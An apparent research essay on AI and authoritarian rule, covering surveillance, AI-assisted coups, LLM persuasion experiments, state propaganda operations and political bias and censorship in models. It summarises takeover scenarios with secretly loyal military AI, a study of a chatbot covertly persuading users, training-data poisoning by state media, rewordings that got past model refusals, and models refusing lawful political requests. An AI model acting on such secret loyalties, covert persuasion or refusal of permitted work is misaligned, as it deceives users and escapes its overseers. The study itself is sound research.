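| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flags people for police | Combines medical, utility and phone data, among others |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by facial recognition | Police use it to find protesters, and the biometric data law exempts them |

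The American, British, Chinese and Russian systems merge data from many sources. The technology does not have to be advanced. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collect the data, but the police detain people based on fairly simple rules.

A surveillance system with many owners is not necessarily safer than one that a ministry controls. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. The owners have no legal or ethical training, the company can't detect misuse by its customers, and informal sharing gives federal agencies a way around state laws. With so many owners, nobody is responsible for the whole network or able to switch it off.

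The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work, so they were likely to find something wrong in every country. They also compared only six systems, all documented in English, so the findings may not hold for others.

The later history of these systems suggests that the type of government matters more than the list of features implies. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, disclosed the results and scrapped it when it did worse than the existing method. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. In Moscow, police used Sfera to detain 141 people over protests in 2022, and arrested some former protesters pre-emptively before public holidays.

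### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

A ruler needs people to act on his surveillance, however good it is. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Clerks can resist more quietly, by losing a file or warning someone on a list.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. In their most direct scenario, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. In others, developers build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, or a small group keeps the most capable models to itself and uses them to plan a takeover. They think established democracies are at risk too, because none of these plots needs many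 human supporters.

A coup that needs fewer people has fewer ways to fail. If any one commander's refusal would stop it, and each commander has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all obey is about 12% with 20 commanders (0.9²⁰) and 73% with three. These figures assume that commanders decide independently, which real officers rarely do. They watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, and a show of confidence may persuade everyone to obey.

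The argument that AI frees governments from relying on people who might refuse orders depends on which jobs AI can do. Language models already do much of the work of programmers and office staff, so a government could replace censors and intelligence analysts well before it could replace infantry. It would still need people to hold a city and to repair the machines. In China, Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new hires were desk officers. This gives some support to the idea that AI replaces police, but desk officers can also refuse orders.

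Iran's government installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, yet many women continued to break it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across the country. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. Regimes have long used foreign fighters when they feared that their own soldiers would not shoot their neighbours. If Iran used them for that reason, the risk that soldiers would refuse still constrained the regime, and AI did not provide a way around it.

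The other assumption is that the AI will obey the ruler rather than the law or its developer. A commercial chatbot refuses some requests, but a government could train its own model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. Such a model could be turned against the ruler, because a system that obeys whoever holds the password will also obey a general who steals it. An engineer could also secretly build in loyalty to someone else. Automation might therefore protect a ruler from the public while making him more vulnerable to the few people who run the systems.

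### What fear does to a ruler's information

People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials who fear for their careers report good news, so dictators often govern on bad information. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI may make this worse. In a democracy, a group harmed by a biased hiring algorithm can protest and has some chance of getting it changed. In an autocracy, the leaders may never find out about the bias. If they act on the model's output, the results become new data that can reinforce the error.

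Henry Farrell later called this argument a claim about what is plausible, and described a test of it, in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). The political scientist Eddie Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and applied a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people say what they really think and a ruler most needs the system to work. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

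Better censorship could add to the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI tools let platforms such as WeChat and Weibo suppress sensitive material proactively instead of deleting it later. Users who expect this will say less, leaving less data to train the next model on.

In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that neither more computing power nor more data is enough to solve the problem. But he also found that data from the free world can improve the censor's accuracy, and in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts warn that repressive governments benefit from such data. This exception is significant for LLMs because they learn from text from all over the world. A model can learn from foreign forums what criticism of the Chinese government looks like, even if nobody in China dares to write it.

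That makes it better at censorship, but it does much less to help a ruler learn what his own people think, because foreign text doesn't contain the opinions that a farmer in Henan has kept to himself. Generative AI might still help with the other source of bad information, officials who falsify their reports. A model could compare their figures with invoices or satellite images, provided that nobody had trained it to please the leader.

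Anastasopoulos and Lian apply a similar argument to software that predicts who will cause trouble. The police must trade false alarms against missed organisers, as in the example of the country of 100 million. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments swing between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then suddenly loosening it.

Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of some bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November the "White Paper" protests spread to several cities, and on 7 December the government lifted many Covid restrictions.

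These events show that people can win a concession under heavy surveillance, although economic strain also pushed the government to give way. They are weaker evidence about AI, since a traffic-light code is a crude tool and better predictions would not have prevented the abuse in Henan. Officials there misused the code on purpose, and may have achieved what they wanted.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A model with fewer false alarms would change it. They are more convincing when they argue that models keep going out of date because people adapt, for example by changing their slang or leaving their phones at home.

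They accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm his identity. Facial recognition does this, so their argument conflicts less with the results from Chinese prefectures than it first appears to. Frightened people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, unless they wear masks to protests. Software that analyses what people write depends much more on their honesty, which is a reason not to expect LLMs to suppress protest as facial recognition seems to have done.

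### Which predictions would separate the two views?

Protests should be rare whether AI gives rulers real control or mainly teaches people to hide their views, so a quiet country is poor evidence for either view. If AI gives rulers real control, the protests that do happen should be small, and the police should usually see them coming. If it mainly teaches people to hide their views, those protests should be large and take the government by surprise. The Chinese study counted events without measuring their size, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers could add estimates of how many people took part.

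Another useful measure would be how quickly governments correct their mistakes. If AI distorts what rulers know, those who rely on it most should take longest to abandon a failing policy. China's Covid lockdowns lasted nearly three years, which fits this prediction, but a stubborn leader could have kept them going without any AI. A better test would compare many local governments that faced the same problem but relied on AI to different degrees.

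Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with two LLMs, a current one and one trained only on censored Chinese text. If the current model stays accurate during a crisis and the other does not, foreign data has largely solved the censor's problem. If both fail, the problem is what Chinese users no longer write, and access to foreign text won't fix it.

If the argument about soldiers and clerks is right, security forces will employ fewer people without the government becoming easier to overthrow, and mutinies will matter less. A regime that buys more AI every year and still has to recruit more riot police would be evidence against this. Lower police hiring in China fits the first of these predictions, but it doesn't show what would happen if the remaining officers refused an order.

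## Does AI propaganda persuade people, and who uses it?

A government needs fewer cameras and riot police if its people believe its version of events. Critics say that generative AI helps governments persuade people by making "tailored propaganda" cheap, but the phrase covers several effects that need separate evidence. A propagandist with a language model can publish more for the same money. The model's arguments may also be more persuasive than a human writer's, or be tailored to each reader. And if anyone can fake a video, people may begin to doubt real ones, which would make it easier for rulers to deny real evidence against them.

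### How much does tailoring add?

Tailored political messages became a widespread worry in 2018, after journalists reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to profile voters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested such tailoring as part of three large experiments, in which adults in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models and gave 76,977 responses. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group.

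The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's first rating, and their own reasons for it, to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that came with details such as each person's age, gender and party, and they used a second model to pick whichever reply it predicted would work best on that particular person. On average, personal information added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. Several other changes made a bigger difference:

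| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much compute to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue from facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.50 |

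But any conversation is somewhat tailored. Someone who tells a chatbot that she worries about her rent will get an answer about rent, whether or not the chatbot has a file on her. This may be one reason talking to a model changed minds 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by one. The 0.43 points measure only the added effect of giving the model personal data. Argyle (2025) also found that personal data adds little, but in that study conversation didn't persuade much better than a single generic message either, which conflicts with the 41–52% result.

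A secret service may still want the file because it could help them decide whom to approach, bribe or threaten. These experiments did not cover those uses.

### Why do models out-argue experts?

In the 2025 experiments, models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the added persuasion, because a model told to invent evidence persuaded people no better than one told to use real evidence.

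*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts in 18,978 text conversations. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, although the canvassers had to type and normally work face to face.

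The models owed most of this advantage to speed, which let them send each person far more text, rather than to superior skill. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. By then, the debaters had also practised against the AI, reread their own earlier conversations and seen what the AI would have said in their place. The extra text only works on someone willing to read several long messages about politics, and the participants were paid to do so.

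The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Voters' choice of president may be harder to influence than their opinions about policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump, Kamala Harris's voters moved almost four points out of 100 toward him. Chatbots arguing for the right made more false claims than those arguing for the left.

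Most of the persuasive effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months later, the models' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. A short-lived effect could be enough for a party that talks to voters in the last week of a campaign, but a ruler who wants lasting belief would have to keep the conversation going for years.

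True arguments are not reliably more persuasive than false ones in these conversations. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and the models could shift belief substantially in either direction. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. But a government with its own model could leave out such limits.

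### Is persuasion the hard part?

In 2023, before most of these experiments, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them because they got their news from familiar outlets. The stories circulated mainly among a small group who were already inclined to believe them. More false stories would not change this, they argued, and more convincing ones would add little, because propagandists could already fake a photograph convincingly and often didn't bother. They also doubted that tailoring false stories to individual readers would make much difference.

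So far, they have been right about tailoring. Newer results go against them on quality, although they were thinking more of articles and pictures than of conversations. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models can persuade, and says that five years ago he would have doubted they could beat experienced campaigners at raising money. He still thinks getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

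One way around the problem of attention is to use a chatbot that people already talk to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments.

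This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it comes close to how people normally use chatbots. People mostly ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, so a chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up may rarely get to discuss it. But the result covers only one policy over two months. The owner of a popular chatbot could do the same on many subjects for years, and one percentage point in a country of 50 million voters is half a million people. Few of them would change their vote over a single policy, but those few could matter in a close election.

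Campaigns that write to strangers have trouble getting replies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million people would get 17,000 replies. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model. Even if the same share of all 17,000 changed sides, the campaign would win over about 8,000 people, or 0.8% of those it texted. The true number would be far lower, since many who reply already agree or soon lose interest.

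AI writes text for almost nothing, but the cost of reaching people also limits how much money it saves. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included both this cost and the cost of the conversation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon, they estimated $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. Newer models may do better. In later experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

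### How far do state operations reach?

Foreign influence operations offer evidence from outside the laboratory, and they too have found it easier to produce material than to find readers. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. The site had begun using generative AI, so Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could compare nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. Output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The articles were no less credible or persuasive than before. This is good evidence that AI increases volume without reducing quality, but publishing more articles does not necessarily bring more readers.

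Investigators who have looked at the audiences for AI propaganda have mostly found them small. OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five campaigns that used its models and rated each on the "Breakout Scale", a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Doppelganger, a Russian network that Meta called the largest and most persistent since 2017, also experimented with AI. CyberScoop reports that Meta rarely saw real users share the network's fake news sites.

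Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, makes fake content with free AI tools and emails examples to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to investigate. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while X had done very little. The emails may be meant to waste the fact-checkers' time, or to get a fake in front of the public through an article debunking it. An operation with a large audience of its own would have less reason to send them.

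These reports probably make influence operations look weaker than they are, because platforms describe only the ones they caught. An undetected operation would have to be large to change the overall picture, though, and the more people an operation reaches, the more of them can notice something odd.

The most detailed account of a propaganda company comes from 399 leaked pages about GoLaxy, a Beijing firm founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson published them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, through Vanderbilt University. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents describe AI-generated personas that adapt to the people they talk to, and contain dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The company denied the allegations. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance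 and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) adds that GoLaxy held about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island.

The files are better evidence of what GoLaxy collects and wants to sell than of what it has achieved. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company had searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts for participants and opinion leaders, and had used fake profiles to reduce opposition to the national security law of 2020. ChatGPT was released two years later, so the operation cannot have depended on today's chatbots. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, says that researchers who examined the accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development. Fully automatic systems still seemed to be mostly in testing.

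Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as part of a large industry that sells "public sentiment" services to Chinese public institutions, including courts, hospitals and tax offices. Most of this work is domestic, and it still relies on many people. The Communist Youth League alone organises about 20 million part-time volunteers to post comments. OpenAI has described a covert Chinese operation that also relied on many staff, with 300 operators in one province according to a status report.

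AI probably helps propaganda more abroad than at home. The Chinese government can already delete posts on domestic platforms and use as many native speakers as it wants, but it has few propagandists who write well in foreign languages, and it can't censor foreign platforms. LLMs help make up for the shortage of foreign-language writers. They also make it cheaper for other firms to enter the propaganda business, as an investigator told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The same article reports that the Trump administration had cut back the offices at the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA that worked with companies against foreign disinformation.

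### Doubt about what is real

Propaganda can also work by making people unsure what to believe. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) catalogues 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented what a prominent politician had done or said, usually with fake video or audio. Such fakes make it easier for a politician caught in a real recording to call it fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

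People have some reason to doubt their ability to spot false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Labels may not help either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy arguments labelled as written by either AI or a human expert. The label made no difference to how much the arguments persuaded them. A label on a fake video might do more, because viewers would learn that the event never happened, whereas learning that AI wrote an argument doesn't make the argument less sound.

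General doubt about whether evidence is real would probably hurt an opposition more than a ruler. Protesters often have only phone footage to prove that soldiers fired on a crowd, and the government just has to make people doubt the footage. But a ruler also needs people to believe some things, such as a warning about an epidemic or a claim that order has returned. Researchers would need to survey the same people over several years, rather than rely on persuasion experiments, to find out whether AI fakes are reducing trust in genuine evidence and whether trust in state media is falling with it.

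Some people who use AI for propaganda also see no need to deceive, like the far-right Telegram users who knew their images were fake. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both India and Taiwan. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. They also thought that talk of "deepfakes" had too much influence on what defenders prepared for.

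### AI advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Parties in democracies use generative AI openly in their campaigns, and the best figures come from the United States. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October there were 220, and spending on them had reached $137 million. Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the money, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Tadepalli puts the total at at least $187 million by the end of the campaign, with about 90% from the Republican side.

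*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that more than 70% of the 220 advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. According to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), no federal rule governs AI in political advertising. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

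Republican sponsors used these tools much more than Democratic ones in this election, at least in the advertisements researchers could identify, but this does not show that AI suits the right. Republicans also held the White House, and a single election can't separate the effect of a party's ideology from that of being in power. Republicans may also have been quicker to adopt a new tool, as Democrats were with online organising in 2008. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that pro-Republican advertisers outspent Democrats across Senate races as a whole for several weeks, so part of the gap may come from bigger budgets. If Democrats catch up in 2028, or lead once they hold the presidency, ideology will look like a much weaker explanation.

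The label "AI advertisement" also covers very different uses. Some sponsors used AI instead of stock footage, which has no obvious political significance, while one advertisement contained a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Inventing a rival's words deprives voters of accurate information about that rival. Under Glasius's definition, this could become part of an authoritarian practice if people in power did it repeatedly and in an organised way. Party spending totals don't show how often advertisements invented a rival's words.

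Republicans did badly in the election, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli infers that the advertisements had little effect, since effective ones should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and the party might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also one-way television spots with AI pictures, while the largest effects in experiments came from long conversations.

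### Do incumbents gain more than challengers?

Better persuasion most helps speakers who already have large audiences. Suppose a government's channels reach 10 million people, an opposition newsletter reaches 100,000, and each persuades 1% of its audience. If AI raises that rate to 2% for both, the government gains 100,000 supporters and the newsletter gains 1,000. The ratio of people persuaded stays at 100 to 1, but the government's lead grows from 99,000 people to 198,000.

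The opposition could do better if AI also enlarged its audience. With cheap video and translation into minority languages, the newsletter might reach a million people, and the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. This depends largely on who controls the channels. In a country with open platforms, a small group has some chance of reaching new people, whereas the Chinese government can order WeChat or Weibo to remove the group's posts, however well written they are. AI would then favour the incumbent because censorship was already in place.

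Challengers could also gain. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with rivals who can pay professionals. The tools need not be expensive. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o once the researchers had a second model choose its replies. Models also had a somewhat larger advantage over human persuaders among people who knew little about an issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed). If this holds under censorship, a dissident's chatbot might be especially effective on subjects the government has kept out of the news, provided people could access it.

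Even if governments and their opponents had equal access to the models, the companies that supply the models would still have power over both. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier can decide which positions its model will argue for and which it will refuse to argue for.

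## Do the models themselves favour authoritarian views?

A chatbot's answers can lean towards one kind of politics even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Testing the finished chatbot alone cannot establish whether the lean comes from the training data, post-training or the system prompt.

Most tests of political leaning place models on a scale from left to right. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared how models would vote with how real parliaments voted, and found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist and negative towards right-conservative parties. Such results reveal little about authoritarianism, since governments of both the left and the right have jailed their critics.

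### Authoritarian answers in tests and in ordinary use

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) directly tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes. Its definition comes from psychology and has three parts: support for harming people when a proper authority approves, readiness to obey authority, and strong commitment to traditional norms.

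Their tests became more realistic as they went on. The models first responded to statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists had written for people, such as the statement that the country needs "a decent dose of law and order instead of more civil rights". In one version, the model picked a point on a scale. In another, it answered in its own words and three other models judged whether it had agreed. The models then responded to 120 short scenarios, each with five possible actions. Finally, they answered 1,000 realistic requests on political subjects, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and a judge model checked each answer for authoritarian views that it did not sufficiently criticise.

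When the models answered the questionnaires in their own words, the estimated share of authoritarian answers ranged from 15% for YandexGPT 5 to 79% for GigaChat, another Russian model. On the realistic requests, the share was only about 1% to 8%. Realistic requests may give a model fewer chances to express such views. Developers may also have trained models to avoid them, but the one case that Einwiller and colleagues could check offers little support for this. The makers of Olmo 3, an open American model, publish its intermediate versions, and the one without any post-training already gave few authoritarian answers to realistic requests.

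The questionnaire figures are less exact than they look. In a hand-checked sample, the three judges caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

An observed rate of 10% therefore becomes 20%, and any error in the judges' own rates also grows. GigaChat's margin of error runs from 52% to 100%.

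Einwiller and colleagues also compare the models with an ideal respondent who never gives an authoritarian answer, rather than with real people, few of whom would score zero. Some of the questionnaires measure related beliefs, such as that the world is dangerous, which a person can hold without wanting a strongman.

### Why a questionnaire for people can mislead about a model

People who say that children should above all obey also tend to favour harsh punishment for criminals, so psychologists can treat the two answers as signs of one underlying attitude. The models' answers often did not go together in this way. On several questionnaires, they were too inconsistent to measure a single attitude, and the statements did not group into the three parts of the definition as they do for people. The questionnaires are also public, so a model may have learned the approved answers without any wider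 change in what it writes.

Scores from picking a point on a scale did not predict a model's rate on realistic requests, such as for an essay on policing. Across 14 separate models (counting the four versions of Olmo among the 17 as one), the correlation was 0.01. It was higher for answers in the model's own words (0.65) and for the scenarios (0.56), but with so few models, the true correlation could be close to zero even for answers in the model's own words.

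Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, got a more reassuring result with the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that is also one of the 15 in AuAu. Eight models rated 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English, their averages were below the midpoint of 3.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 1.89. People in the 1950s averaged about 3.84.

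The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Suppose a model scores 1 on 24 of the statements and 5 on the other six. Its average is 1.8, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would call non-authoritarian, but Einwiller and colleagues would count a fifth of its answers as authoritarian.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the eight models about the current leaders of 197 countries. In English, all eight rated leaders of democracies more favourably on average than leaders of autocracies. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six of them. The models then named role models for 222 nationalities. Of the politicians they named, 36% in English and 42% in Mandarin were authoritarian, among them Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. These figures are weaker evidence of approval than they sound, because the models seem to have treated "role model" as meaning a famous or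 important person. Most famous politicians will be autocrats in a country that has mostly been ruled by them.

### Does it matter where a model comes from?

Einwiller and colleagues found no link between where a model came from and how often it gave authoritarian answers. The three models with unusually high rates were Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from the European Union and GigaChat from Russia.

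*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found differences by country of origin. The study asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive values, and Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

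Both results can be right, because a model can reject the idea that obedience is the highest virtue and still describe Xi Jinping warmly, particularly in Chinese. Einwiller and colleagues tested general attitudes, only in English, and included just two Chinese models. Buyl and colleagues asked about named people, and their sharpest comparison was between models working in their home languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 realistic prompts, helps to explain the difference. It found that language had a larger effect than the developer's country on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the developer's country better predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy. An English-only test would miss much of the effect of language on the China-related issues.

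### State media in the training data

Language matters partly because a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, and the Chinese state wrote or commissioned a good deal of that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for wording from state-scripted news articles and a Communist Party study app. They found long overlaps in 3.1 million documents, which was only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, up to 24% contained such overlaps.

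Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether such text could change a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, an open-weight American model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country. It still called China autocratic after training on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages instead, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

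Widely used American models show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China without knowing which language each prompt was in, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries where most speakers of the country's main language live. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. This comparison cannot establish a cause by itself, but together with the Llama experiment it makes training data a likely cause.

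This is some of the better evidence for the tilt claim. A government that controls its press can influence a foreign company's model without owning it, regulating it or even trying to. Its outlets are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and its censors delete what critics write. Developers could select their data more carefully, but blocking known government and news sites would leave most of the copied wording in place, because only 12% of the matching documents came from those sites.

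### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Chinese rules also require developers to restrict political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

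Chinese training data does not fully explain these refusals, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just more cautious or less capable in general. ChatGLM refused least, and the version tested predated the rules, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower rate.

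*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which requests models refuse. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user towards official channels. The table shows the share of English-language requests that models refused.

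| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused many requests to organise people even in support of the government (54%, compared with 24% for only expressing support). This resembles what earlier research found on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although most of the models could tell these from requests to organise people when asked to classify them. Refusing such criticism does not help a ruler who wants to hear complaints before they turn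 into protests.

American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, which is hard to explain by Chinese law alone. Their developers may have trained them to be careful with requests that could endanger a user, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The restrictions are also easy to get around. In a separate test, an automated search for new wordings got an answer to about three-quarters of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. Most people will not try dozens of wordings, though, and in Chinese they may not notice a refusal. In that language, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly declining it, compared with 2% in English.

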